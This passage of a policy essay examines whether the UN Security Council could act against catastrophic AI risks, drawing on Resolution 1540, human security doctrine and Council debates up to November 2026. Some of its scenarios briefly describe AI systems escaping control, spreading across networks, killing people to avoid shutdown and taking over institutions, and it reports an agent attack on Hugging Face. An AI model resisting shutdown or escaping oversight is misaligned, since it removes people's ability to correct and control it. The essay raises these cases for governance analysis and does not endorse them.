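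Several governments that wanted to stop terrorists from getting these weapons still disliked the method. Algeria's ambassador, Abdallah Baali, supported the resolution as an exceptional step but said that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate for the international community. The ambassador of Spain, a sponsor of the resolution, approvingly described the Council as "legislating for the entire international community". India's ambassador, Nambiar (2004), objected in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* that the Council was assuming "legislative and treaty-making powers". He warned that India would not accept outside rules on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction if they conflicted with its constitution or national interests.

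Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, had argued that the threat was not imminent and that existing treaties could deal with it, but he voted for the resolution after the sponsors had revised it three times. The final text protects the existing treaties, and the sponsors had assured members that any use of force would need a new decision. Immediately after the unanimous vote, Akram said that the UN Security Council "cannot legislate for the world", according to the record of its *4956th meeting* (2004).

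The objectors lost the legal argument, at least in practice, because governments have treated the resolution as binding ever since. But they were right that the Council was legislating, in the sense most people use the word, because it made a permanent rule for every country without a particular dispute in view. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst count only one earlier case, the resolution on terrorism that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. A minimal world organization has no general power to legislate, so a defender of the resolution would have to call it a narrow exception for a danger almost everyone recognized. That defence is reasonable for rules about nerve gas, but it would be weaker for rules about training AI models, because governments still disagree about how dangerous the models are.

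Almost eighteen years after the deadline, 185 states had submitted a first report and eight had not, according to a United Nations summary from the run-up to the 2022 review. But these reports mainly describe national laws and do not show whether a customs officer would recognize a suspicious piece of laboratory equipment. According to the resolution, some states lack the money, expertise or legal framework to comply. An equivalent rule for AI would run into this problem sooner, since very few governments have anything like Britain's AI Security Institute.

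The Resolution 1540 committee was supposed to last no more than two years, but WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022) reports that the Council has extended it to November 2032.

### A group uses AI to build a pathogen

The law is clearest when a group uses an AI model to develop a contagious pathogen as a weapon. The Council has already found that the spread of biological weapons threatens international peace, and every state must already outlaw what the group is doing. Whether the group learned its methods from an AI model or a person makes no legal difference. If a government sheltered the group, the Council could impose sanctions or authorize force.

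The position of the company that made the model is less clear. Criminal law usually requires an accomplice to know about the crime, and the company may have seen only innocent-looking questions about cell cultures. A state's duty to control related materials might still apply. A model that can design a pathogen is a technology useful for making weapons, so a state that put such models on its control list would have to secure them and restrict their export. It is unclear whether a state that lists no models has the same duty. In 2004 Pakistan argued that lists drawn up by closed groups of exporting countries could not automatically bind other countries.

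The Council could resolve much of this uncertainty with another resolution naming certain biological models as related materials. This would be a modest step, because the weapon and the feared harm would be the same as in 2004. The resolution would do little, though, about a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

### A government allows unsafe training

Suppose instead that a government lets a company train a system that most outside experts consider unsafe. Nobody has been hurt yet, and neither the government nor the company wants to hurt anyone.

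Resolution 1540 would probably not apply. It concerns nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and its definition of a non-state actor excludes anyone acting under a state's lawful authority. A company with a government licence has a good argument that it is acting under such authority. If the country has no AI law, the company breaks no rule, but it is unclear whether that amounts to "lawful authority".

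The Council could still investigate. If neighbouring governments protested, there would be a dispute between states, and Article 34 requires little more than that. Binding measures would need a finding that the training was a threat to the peace, and the main difficulty in making that finding is uncertainty.

The Charter allows the Security Council to act before a disaster. Article 1 lists the "prevention and removal of threats to the peace" among the UN's purposes, and a threat is a harm that has not happened yet. The Council also acted in 2004 before any terrorist had used a nuclear weapon. Security Council Report argues for acting early on practical grounds, since the dangers of a new technology may become obvious only after it is in wide use, when they are harder to contain.

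But the 2004 precedent covers only uncertainty about whether terrorists would get a nuclear bomb. Nobody doubted that such a bomb could destroy a city. Experts disagree about whether an advanced AI system could cause a catastrophe at all, and METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's methods might fail to detect a rising risk. The Charter sets no standard of proof for such a case. Security Council Report notes that Council members also have no single, shared source of analysis on how new technologies affect peace.

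The Security Council could probably still lawfully find that AI risk is a threat to the peace. The Tadić judges let the Council decide whether a threat exists, and it would be hard to show that trying to prevent mass death contradicts the UN's purposes. The more serious worry is that such a loose test could also justify a bad decision. A government that wanted to slow down a foreign rival could call that rival's next AI model a threat to the peace, and there would be no agreed standard for showing that it was wrong.

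The finding would also need a narrow subject. Russia has questioned how AI as an overarching theme relates to the Council's mandate, and on this point it has a case. In 2004 the Council identified the proliferation of chemical weapons, rather than chemistry in general, as a threat to the peace. For AI, it would have to identify a dangerous activity, such as training systems above a certain level of ability without agreed safeguards, and governments would then argue about the level.

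Enforcement would have to go through the state, because Article 25 binds UN members and not companies. The Council could order the government to stop the training, or order every other country to stop selling it chips. Council measures can also reach private people and organizations, as the UN terrorism list and the Yugoslav tribunal's trials of individuals show, but they depend mostly on governments to carry them out. If the company's own government refused, the Council would need to pressure it, and that government might be one of the five with a veto.

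### An AI system spreads with nobody in charge

The last case is an AI system that copies itself between computer networks and that nobody can reliably stop. No government sent it, and its developer may have tried to shut it down.

The Charter does not say that a threat to the peace must have a perpetrator, although an act of aggression requires an aggressor. Resolution 1540 named no perpetrator, and in 2014 the Security Council called the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace. So the Council could find a threat to the peace without identifying a culprit, especially if the AI system was disabling power stations or governments had started to blame each other for it.

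The difficulty is choosing measures. The Tadić judges described Chapter VII measures as coercive towards the state or group responsible and as requiring all other members to help. If no one is responsible for the threat, the Council has no one to coerce, but it could still give every state orders, such as to disconnect infected data centres, preserve records and share information about how the system spreads. Article 41 fits such orders well, since its examples include the interruption of "other means of communication". Security Council Report notes that lawyers have cited those words in support of measures against digital networks.

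Force is much harder to justify. Article 42 mentions air, sea and land forces, and some lawyers argue that its purpose also allows the Council to authorize cyber operations. That may be right, but the affected computers would be in countries that had done nothing wrong, and disabling them could shut down a hospital along with the AI system. If a government did not consent, the Council would be acting against a country that was itself a victim, under powers designed to stop aggressors.

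Time would also be short. Resolution 1540 took several months to negotiate, while in AISI's fastest test run an AI broke into a well-protected network in about five hours. To be useful, orders would have to be in place before an emergency, which means persuading governments to agree to them while the danger is still uncertain.

### Do states already have a duty to regulate?

The objection that the Council was legislating would be weaker if international law already required states to control catastrophic AI risk, because the Council would then be enforcing an existing duty instead of creating one.

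Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that such a duty exists. They start from the claim that AI might cause human extinction and that experts generally agree the probability, though unknown, is above zero. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

Druzin and colleagues then apply the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law. Under this principle, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone preventive measures when delay could cause serious and irreversible harm. They regard it as a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life, which they argue requires governments to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that the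 two principles together oblige states to regulate AI now.

The right to life is the more secure of the two. Human rights bodies expect governments to protect people from reasonably foreseeable dangers, including those created by private companies. A state that ignored repeated warnings about a particular system and let people die would have a poor defence.

The precautionary principle has weaker legal support. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact legal contours are debated. In 2011 judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, which falls short of a settled rule. Applying the principle to AI would also extend it from polluted rivers and depleted fisheries to a danger whose existence experts dispute. The argument needs that extension, because without it a government could reply that extinction by AI is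 not reasonably foreseeable.

Even if the duty exists, it may not require much. One government might ban the largest training runs, while another might require a safety report and a working off switch, and both could claim to have taken precautions. They could also point out that holding back AI does harm if it delays new medicines. A court could condemn a government for doing nothing, but it would have trouble saying which of these policies the law requires.

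There is also a philosophical difficulty, because Habermas based the world organization's authority on negative duties, whereas Druzin and colleagues argue for a positive duty to take protective action. One could try to restate this as a duty not to endanger other countries. States have already agreed to a similar norm for cyberspace, that they should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. But that norm is voluntary, and a training accident may be neither a wrongful act nor something the government knew about.

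A duty on states also would not automatically give the Council a power. Governments regularly violate human rights treaties without threatening international peace, and the Council can find a threat where nobody has broken the law. An accepted duty would help the Council mainly before any Article 39 finding. International judges have held since the 1920s that a matter stops being purely domestic once a state has international obligations about it. A government with a recognized duty to control dangerous AI could therefore no longer answer every question about its companies by citing Article 2(7). At the moment it still can, and it has a respectable legal argument for refusing to discuss the subject.

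## Does human security widen the mandate too far?

A government that refuses to discuss its AI companies at the UN relies on the old idea that security means protecting the state. Human security is the doctrine that security means protecting people, and not only states, from severe and widespread threats. If the Council's mandate covered security in this sense, a government could hardly call a danger to its own population a private matter. But the mandate would also cover AI harms that nobody would call a catastrophe, such as losing a job or being refused a loan.

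### A doctrine with two versions

The idea of human security became prominent through the *Human Development Report 1994*, published by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which works on poverty. The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq directed the report. Written just after the Cold War ended, it urged governments to invest in human development instead of arms.

The 1994 definition, quoted in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2014* (2014), covers both safety from constant threats such as hunger, disease, crime and repression and protection from "sudden and hurtful disruptions" to daily life. The 1994 report also listed seven dimensions of security: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political. Personal security, which mostly means protection from physical violence, is close to the traditional idea. Economic security goes much further, because it means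 an assured basic income, which UNDP estimated only about a quarter of the world's people had.

Gasper and Gómez (2014) point out in *Evolution of Thinking and Research on Human and Personal Security 1994-2013* that the seven categories often match the names of government ministries. They think this helps explain why the list has lasted despite having no exact conceptual basis.

People often sum up the doctrine in two phrases from a 1941 speech by President Franklin Roosevelt, "freedom from fear" and "freedom from want". UNDP wanted both, but some of the doctrine's supporters have since focused on freedom from fear. Their narrow version of human security protects individuals from violence, including violence by their own government. The broad version adds hunger, disease and natural disasters, which kill far more people than war, genocide and terrorism combined. It sometimes also includes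 poverty and affronts to dignity.

The Human Security Report, a survey of political violence around the world, uses the narrow version because other annual publications already cover poverty and disease, and because a concept that covers both genocide and affronts to dignity is of little use for analysing policy. Gasper describes a still narrower definition, by the political scientists Neil MacFarlane and Yuen Foong Khong, that counts only threats to physical survival from organized, intentional violence.

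Kofi Annan's High-level Panel defined threats to international security broadly in the United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004). An event or process counted if it caused "large-scale death or lessening of life chances" and also weakened states, the units that make up the international system. The Panel's six groups of threats included poverty, infectious disease and environmental damage as well as war between states. Annan repeated the definition in the United Nations' *Courage to fulfil our responsibilities*, but called these threats to "international peace and security", which is closer to the Charter's language.

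The Panel called for new institutional arrangements for economic and social threats, and did not want the Security Council to run the fight against poverty. But it gave the Council a role in responding to extreme outbreaks of disease, natural or deliberate. It said the Council should be ready to order compliance if a government refused access to World Health Organization investigators, and should support a quarantine that a state could not manage alone.

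The UN General Assembly agreed on a broad definition of human security, without a vote, in *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security of the 2005 World Summit* (2012). The definition covers widespread challenges to people's "survival, livelihood and dignity". But the text rules out force and coercive measures, creates no new legal obligations, and has the international community help governments "upon their request". It also separates human security from the responsibility to protect, the principle that other states may act through the Council when a government fails to protect its people from genocide and similar crimes.

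Governments therefore accepted the broad doctrine on condition that nobody could use it to coerce them. That condition largely rules out basing binding AI measures on the doctrine. A government that let a company train a dangerous system could agree that human security mattered and still point out that it had not requested help.

### What the Council did when asked to widen its scope

The Council began considering such threats before the Assembly defined the doctrine. In 2000 it discussed HIV/AIDS as a threat to international peace and security. By then, according to the United Nations panel, the disease was killing more people in Africa each year than had died in battle in all the civil wars of the 1990s. On July 17 of that year, all fifteen members voted for Resolution 1308, the Council's first on a health issue.

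Supporters argued that AIDS could destabilize countries by killing their soldiers, officials and teachers, and that peacekeepers could catch or spread it. Others thought it was a terrible disease but not a security matter. R. P. Eddy, the American official who drafted the resolution, had almost laughed a few years earlier when a colleague suggested the connection. The resolution mainly asked governments to consider voluntary testing and counselling for troops on peacekeeping missions. The Panel admitted four years later that it could only guess at the long-term effect of AIDS on governments. Botswana, which had one of the highest infection rates in the world, remained a stable democracy.

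The Council was bolder about Ebola. On September 18, 2014, it unanimously adopted Resolution 2177, which called the extent of the outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security. The resolution had 134 sponsors, the most in the Council's history. Liberia and Sierra Leone had only recently recovered from civil wars, and the Council feared that the epidemic would cause unrest and undo the peace.

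Nobody voted against it, but there is good reason to be cautious about treating a disease as a security problem, because governments may respond with soldiers. A month before the vote, Liberian troops had sealed off a slum in the capital and fired on residents who tried to get out. The Council, by contrast, asked governments to send medical help and to lift general travel and border restrictions, and it ordered no sanctions.

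Climate change divided the Council. In 2020 Germany circulated a draft resolution but never put it to a vote because, as The Wire reported, China, Russia and the United States were hostile. A year later Ireland and Niger proposed another, which Crisis Group's *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021) describes as fairly modest. The draft called for better UN analysis of how climate change affects unstable countries, and for a report from the Secretary-General by December 2023.

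On December 13, 2021, Russia vetoed the draft. Twelve members voted for it, India also voted against it, and China abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* summarizes the debate. Ireland's ambassador argued that the Council would be using tools it already had. Niger's ambassador asked why the Council could adopt a resolution on COVID-19 but not on climate. Norway's ambassador said the aim was to prevent conflict, not to take over the work of other UN bodies.

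Russia replied that each conflict has its own complicated causes, and that a general theory about climate would distract from them. India's objection was more about power. In *Action on Draft resolution on Security in the Context of Climate Change*, Tirumurti (2021) argued that every country already negotiated on climate under a UN treaty that works by consensus. The Council does not require consensus, and most developing countries have no seat on it. He warned that if the Council took over, "a few states will then have a free-hand".

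This description exaggerated the draft, which asked for analysis and a report. But Tirumurti was looking ahead to what the Council might do once climate was on its agenda, and the wording of one resolution could not determine that.

The Council widened its scope for a particular epidemic and for the health of its own peacekeepers, but a permanent member vetoed a draft resolution on a general theme with large economic consequences. Even the resolutions that passed contained only requests. They are decent precedents for a Council debate on AI, or for a finding during an actual emergency, but poor ones for ordering governments to regulate an industry.

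### What calling something a security threat does

In 2021, China's ambassador told the Council to avoid the "securitization" of climate issues. Securitization means presenting an issue as an existential threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. The Danish scholar Ole Wæver introduced the term, and in 1998 he developed the theory with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde.

In their account, someone with standing, usually a political leader, first claims that something people value will not survive unless they act at once. It might be the state, a nation or the natural environment. The issue is securitized only if the audience accepts this claim. The leader can then take measures that people would normally reject, such as secrecy, emergency spending or the suspension of ordinary rules.

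The theory applies to real threats too. An asteroid on course for the earth would be a real danger, and a government that said so would still be securitizing it. Wæver worried that when an issue becomes a matter of survival, people who ask about costs or propose a compromise look irresponsible. He therefore generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where people can bargain over them.

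Securitization takes a legal form in the Security Council. When the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can impose measures that a government could otherwise refuse. The audience that has to accept the finding is very small, since nine of the fifteen members are enough if no permanent member objects. This is a strong reason to make such findings rarely, but not to rule them out, because some dangers do move too fast for ordinary bargaining and securitization theory gives no test for recognizing them.

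The broad version of human security gives no such test either. Paris (2001), in *Human Security*, called the term "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness" and said it gave little help to policymakers who must choose between competing goals. Suppose a government can afford to screen orders for synthetic DNA or to retrain workers who lost their jobs to AI, but not both. Both protect people from threats to their lives or livelihoods, so the doctrine recommends both and doesn't help the government choose.

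Gasper and Gómez argue that a definition should not rank threats in advance, because circumstances differ and any threat can become the most serious one in some place at some time. They recommend broad surveys to find the worst dangers, followed by detailed studies of those. This is sensible advice for a planning ministry, which can revise its priorities the next year. It is much less suitable for deciding what the Council may impose on a country, because a government needs to know beforehand which of its activities could bring sanctions.

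### Six AI harms

An engineered pandemic is the easiest case. If a group uses AI to design a pathogen and releases it, this is organized, intentional violence that threatens people's survival, so even MacFarlane and Khong's definition includes it. If the same pathogen escaped from a company's laboratory by accident, just as many people could die, but there would be no violence, so strictly only the broad version would apply. However, the Council did not require violence when it dealt with Ebola.

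Loss of control is a hard case for the narrow version of human security. An AI system that killed people to avoid being shut down would be a violent threat to individuals in the ordinary sense. But it is unclear whether the violence would be "intentional", since no human would have wanted it and people disagree about whether software can have intentions. It would be odd if the Council's authority depended on that question.

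An AI system might also take control of important institutions without hurting anyone. Lasting loss of human control counts as an AI catastrophe, but a definition based on violence would miss it. The Panel's test covers this case better, because governments that could no longer control what happened on their territory would have been undermined as states, and their people would probably have lost most of their power to shape their own lives. The narrow version needs a small extension to cover sudden mass death and the forcible loss of self-government, whether or not a person intended them.

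Whether a failure of critical services falls under the narrow or the broad version depends partly on its cause. A hostile government that used AI to cut off a city's electricity in winter would be attacking its inhabitants, and the narrow version would apply if people were likely to die. If an AI system managing the grid made a mistake, the result would be one of UNDP's "sudden and hurtful disruptions", which belong to the broad version. Most such failures would be for engineers and the national regulator to handle. A failure could still fall within the Council's remit if it spread across borders and killed on a large scale, or if a nuclear-armed neighbour mistook it for an attack.

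Mass unemployment counts only under the broad version, as a loss of economic security. The argument that unemployment causes poverty and poverty causes war doesn't justify including it in the narrow version. The United Nations panel did find that poverty was strongly associated with the outbreak of civil war, but an association across many countries doesn't show that job losses in a particular country will lead to fighting. The same reasoning would also make interest rates and school budgets security matters. Unemployed people would need money, training or new work, and the Council has none of these to give.

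Surveillance threatens political security, another of UNDP's seven dimensions. A government that uses AI to read everyone's messages may frighten people into silence without violence, so the narrow version leaves this out. The narrow version does cover a government that uses face recognition to find members of a minority and send them to camps. Widespread imprisonment and persecution of civilians can be crimes against humanity, which Habermas's negative duties already forbid. A minimal world organization could therefore act against the persecution under its human rights function, without claiming authority over cameras or software in general.

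Biased decisions are the furthest from the mandate. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, with the help of software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Many families fell into debt, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The broad version of human security covers this case because people lost income and dignity. Even the Panel's definition would probably exclude it, because the harm did not undermine the Dutch state. Journalists, members of parliament and courts exposed the injustice, though slowly and after much damage, and it is hard to see what the Security Council could have added.

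### What a minimal organization would lose

A minimal world organization that adopted the broad version of human security would give up most of what makes it minimal, because it is not supposed to decide how far its own powers reach. If security includes livelihood and dignity, almost any policy affects it, and the organization could take up a new subject by calling it a threat, without states having to amend the treaty. The Security Council's counter-terrorism powers grew quickly after 2001, even though they started from the narrower subject of violence.

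It would also lose its claim to need only modest democratic support. That claim depends on shared outrage at the worst wrongs, and people don't agree to the same extent on how long an unemployed translator should receive benefits, or how much privacy to give up for safer streets. On Habermas's argument, these questions need voters or negotiated compromise, and a body of fifteen governments offers little of either.

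A wider mandate would also make enforcement more selective. Habermas wanted the organization to act non-selectively, and the Council already falls far short of this with only a short list of wrongs to address. If it were responsible for every serious harm, it would lack the time and money to deal with most of them, and its members would choose the cases that suited them.

### Whose fears count as security?

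A narrow mandate can also be unjust. Powerful states decide which dangers the Council takes seriously, and they tend to choose the ones they fear themselves. Many people in the Philippines or Kenya may have more reason to fear AI taking over outsourced office work than AI escaping human control. If only loss of control counts as a security issue, the world's strongest institution will address the worries of rich countries and leave the poor to rely on agencies that can only ask for money.

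The United Nations Panel gave good evidence of such neglect. The Security Council reacted to the attacks of September 11, 2001 within a day. In 1994 Rwanda, with one thirty-sixth of the American population, suffered the equivalent of three such attacks every day for a hundred days. Two weeks into the genocide, the Council withdrew most of its peacekeepers. The first major international programme on AIDS came six years after doctors identified the disease. The Panel wondered whether the world would have been so slow if AIDS had cut life expectancy by thirty years outside Africa.

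The Rwandan genocide is not an argument for a wider definition, however. Genocide is about as clear a case of violence as there is. The Council had the authority it needed but lacked the will to use it, and a longer list of threats would not have changed that.

AIDS is a better example for the broad version, because it is a disease and its neglect was real. But patients needed drugs, clinics and money. By the Panel's figures, international spending on AIDS rose from about $250 million in 1996 to $2.8 billion in 2002, when the need was more than $10 billion a year. A Council resolution could draw attention to that shortfall, and perhaps did, but it could not provide the money.

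Poorer countries disagree about whether a wider mandate would help them. Niger, one of the world's poorest countries, co-sponsored the climate draft because it was already living with drought and armed conflict. India thought the draft would let rich countries escape promises they had made elsewhere. Kenya voted in favour but would not sponsor it, and Crisis Group counted 26 of the 54 African states among the 113 sponsors. Some of the others may have been indifferent or missed the deadline, but the numbers don't show that poorer countries were united in wanting the Council to have more power.

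UNDP suggested a better answer than widening the Security Council's mandate when it proposed a separate Economic Security Council in 1994, along with global taxes. Governments never created the new council, and ten years later the Panel still described the institutions for global economic and social questions as "woefully inadequate". Those who want to keep the Security Council's mandate narrow need to take that failure seriously, because it is fair to send a country with mass unemployment to another forum only if that forum exists and can help.

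## What has the Security Council done about AI?

The Security Council has debated AI since July 2023 but has never used its binding powers to address it. No resolution deals with AI as a danger in its own right, and the Council has not found AI to be a threat to the peace. Its members have made many speeches, agreed on a few non-binding statements and, in November 2026, started an informal group of experts.

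Unlike a resolution, a presidential statement needs the agreement of all fifteen Council members, and it creates no obligations. In an open debate, countries outside the Council may speak, and the meeting often ends without a decision. Individual members can host informal gatherings called Arria-formula meetings, which do not count as Council meetings.

### Promise and peril, 2023 and 2024

The Security Council held its first meeting on AI on July 18, 2023, called by Britain, which held the rotating presidency that month. In *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, predicted immense gains for humanity and said that nobody could yet fully comprehend the changes AI would bring. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told members that governments could not leave AI to private companies alone.

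Council members raised different concerns. China did not want AI to become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Russia's deputy ambassador doubted that the Council should discuss AI and preferred to leave it to specialists in other forums.

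In October 2024 the Council agreed on a presidential statement about scientific developments in general, promising to consider their effects on peace more systematically. At that meeting the British ambassador, Barbara Woodward, argued that the Council "must remain ahead of emerging threats", and named AI among them (*The UK is committed to ensuring that technological progress serves*). On this view the Council may take up a technology before it has contributed to any conflict.

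The United States called the second formal meeting on AI, held on December 19, 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. One of the scientists who spoke was Yann LeCun, who is well known for doubting predictions that AI will destroy humanity. The United States was then a leading supporter of UN work on AI. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, thanked the Americans for their leadership, including on the General Assembly's first AI resolution.

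China's ambassador, Fu Cong, complained about "discriminatory barriers" and said that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI (Zhang, 2024, *China's envoy*). He was probably referring in part to American controls on chip exports. His second objection could also be made against a body as small as the Council, although he did not say so.

### The open debate of September 2025

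South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired an open debate of the Council on September 24, 2025. This time the Council heard a detailed warning about loss of control from Bengio, who said that some AI systems might surpass most people at most mental tasks within five to ten years and could eventually operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control". According to the transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he asked governments to plan for this even if the probability was small. He also wanted research on verification, because countries that do not trust each other will need ways to check that an agreement is being kept.

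Few of the governments took up that warning at length. In the United Nations' official summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, leaders discussed automated weapons, cyberattacks and the gap between rich and poor countries. Somalia's president feared "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister said Africa refused to become a "lab rat". Poland's president thought the Council could take the lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict.

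Russia's representative said, citing the International Monetary Fund, that AI might take over nearly 40 percent of jobs worldwide. He added that the widening gap between countries could lead to new conflicts. This argument was surprising because Russia had doubted whether AI was the Council's business, yet the argument would bring even employment policy within the Council's reach.

Among the permanent members, Britain came closest to Bengio's concern. In *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told members that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was "on the horizon". The Chinese delegate said governments urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).

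The United States had reversed its position since December, after a change of president. Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* identifies him as the speaker. He also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the fixations that he said endangered progress.

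### Smaller steps before the frontier AI meeting

On December 31, 2025, four Council members issued a joint statement on AI. It represented the position of only those four governments, since a presidential statement, which is made on behalf of the Council, requires the agreement of all fifteen members.

In 2026 the Council first turned to uses of AI that fit its ordinary work. On September 2 it held an informal dialogue on how AI could help prevent and resolve conflicts. On September 11 it held a meeting on terrorism to mark the twenty-fifth anniversary of the 2001 attacks, and members planned to adopt their first presidential statement on the subject in five years. Talks on the text were reportedly tense, partly because of new language on technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), which carries UN News reports.

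Terrorism should be the easiest subject on which to agree on such language. The Council has had extensive counter-terrorism powers since 2001, and the technology clauses concerned militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms, which no government publicly defends. If members struggled to agree on a few non-binding phrases about terrorism, they are a long way from agreeing on orders about how companies may train models.

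### France's case for the Council

Less than two weeks later, on September 23, the Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety of increasingly capable AI, including possible loss of control. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. By the UN's count, 128 of the 194 statements in that month's General Debate mentioned AI, up from five statements four years before. The secretary-general, António Guterres, had just named "runaway AI" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality.

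France held the presidency and had to explain why AI was a matter for the Council. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise, which can serve peaceful or harmful ends, more accessible in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. A chemist who can make certain pesticides, for example, already knows part of what it takes to make a nerve agent. The need for long training has limited how many people have such knowledge, and AI could remove that limit.

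The argument about biological and chemical weapons builds on Resolution 1540. The Council already treats the spread of these weapons as a threat, so it can reasonably take an interest in a technology that spreads the ability to make them. The cyber part of the argument is weaker because the resolution does not cover hacking tools.

The argument also needs a limit, because universities and textbooks spread dual-use expertise too. France would have to show that a particular kind of model gives attackers far more help than they could get elsewhere. The evidence for this is stronger for hacking than for biology.

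A larger problem is that the argument does not cover loss of control, the newest subject on the programme, because an AI system can escape its overseers without teaching anyone a dangerous skill. The case for involving the Council in loss of control would need other grounds, such as harm across borders.

Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, report that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, urged countries to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. He said that people's ability to understand and control the risks had to keep pace with AI's capabilities. He also compared the moment to the start of the atomic age, when, he said, the world had to regulate the atom. That comparison does not clearly favour the Council, because states have controlled nuclear technology largely through treaties and a specialized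 agency.

### What the experts and executives asked for

Four guests addressed the Council: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Altman and Amodei, who head leading AI developers, were as alarmed as Bengio, a professor. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

Bengio made the most demanding proposals. He wanted an agreement that no company or country would develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to satisfy independent experts that a system was safe before training it, and again before releasing it. Governments would license frontier AI, as they do medicines and aircraft, and require companies to carry liability insurance. He told members that the race was "the product of choices", rejecting the companies' claim that competition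 gives them no choice.

Altman put a similar burden on companies, saying they should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align it, monitor it and keep it safe. But he asked less of governments. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common standards for measuring abilities and assessing risks, and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and the operators of essential services could warn each other about threats. He also wanted democratic governments to shape the most important decisions. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that these "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

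Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common safety tests and for ways to verify that states keep their commitments.

Delangue disagreed with part of this. Although his company, Hugging Face, had been the victim of the July attack, he warned against fear and science-fiction imagery. He thought the main danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He proposed more open-source AI and a duty to share full records of what agents had done. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so he had a stake in his proposal, as the other executives did in theirs.

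All four men wanted better reporting of AI incidents. This would require shared definitions, a place to send reports and people competent to read them. It is close to what Habermas calls technical coordination, and governments could set it up without the Council's power to impose sanctions. Licensing is different because national governments would issue the licences, and the Council could oblige them to do so only by making a general rule for every country, as it did in 2004. In the published accounts, none of the guests asked the Council to make such a rule or to declare a threat to the peace.

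### The other permanent members reply

Kratsios replied for the United States that concern about control of AI was "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global structures. In remarks quoted by the Center on International Cooperation, he warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

This was somewhat milder than his 2025 speech, in which he had treated the risk itself as an obstacle. He now objected mainly to the remedy. But the United States had not changed its position on whether an international body should have authority over AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that day that Trump had called such oversight a "globalist scheme". The American objection applies to every world body, however the Council's mandate is read, so a better legal argument from France would be unlikely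 to change it.

Fu Cong, again speaking for China, said countries should be free to choose their own AI technology. He warned against cliques that force others to take sides and against major powers seeking "digital hegemony", and he promoted open-source models, in which Chinese companies are strong. China does not object to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Since 2024, China has fairly consistently wanted the UN to have a role and developing countries to have a say. The General Assembly, where every country has a vote, suits those aims better than the Council does.

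Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks meant first of all keeping AI under human control. Shang and Tan report his view that each state should decide on these controls for itself, and that international dialogue should be inclusive, consensual and intergovernmental. The call for intergovernmental dialogue was pointed, since a professor and three company executives had just addressed the meeting. In 2023 Russia had doubted the Council's role, and its new position leaves the Council hardly anything to decide. Almost everyone, including Russia, accepts human control as a goal, but they disagree over who may enforce it.

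Britain has supported the Council's involvement throughout, though its reasons have changed. In 2023 Cleverly spoke of immense gains from AI. The current foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the executives were telling governments "in stark terms" that companies could not prevent disaster by themselves, and he agreed. He called for transparency from AI companies and better protection against accidents.

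France and Britain wanted common international rules, China would accept oversight in a UN framework it found fair, and the United States and Russia rejected international control for different reasons. The meeting produced no resolution.

### The debate of November 2026

Two months later, on November 24, the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an age of rapid technological change, which widened the subject again. Guterres told members they had "a special duty" to make sure competition over new technologies did not destabilize international peace.

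He was asking the Council only to deal with rivalry between states, which has always been its job. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he wanted governments to use two newer bodies created by the General Assembly to agree on basic standards for frontier AI and common methods for verifying its risks. He also called for a multilateral framework with independent oversight, but did not assign that oversight to the Council.

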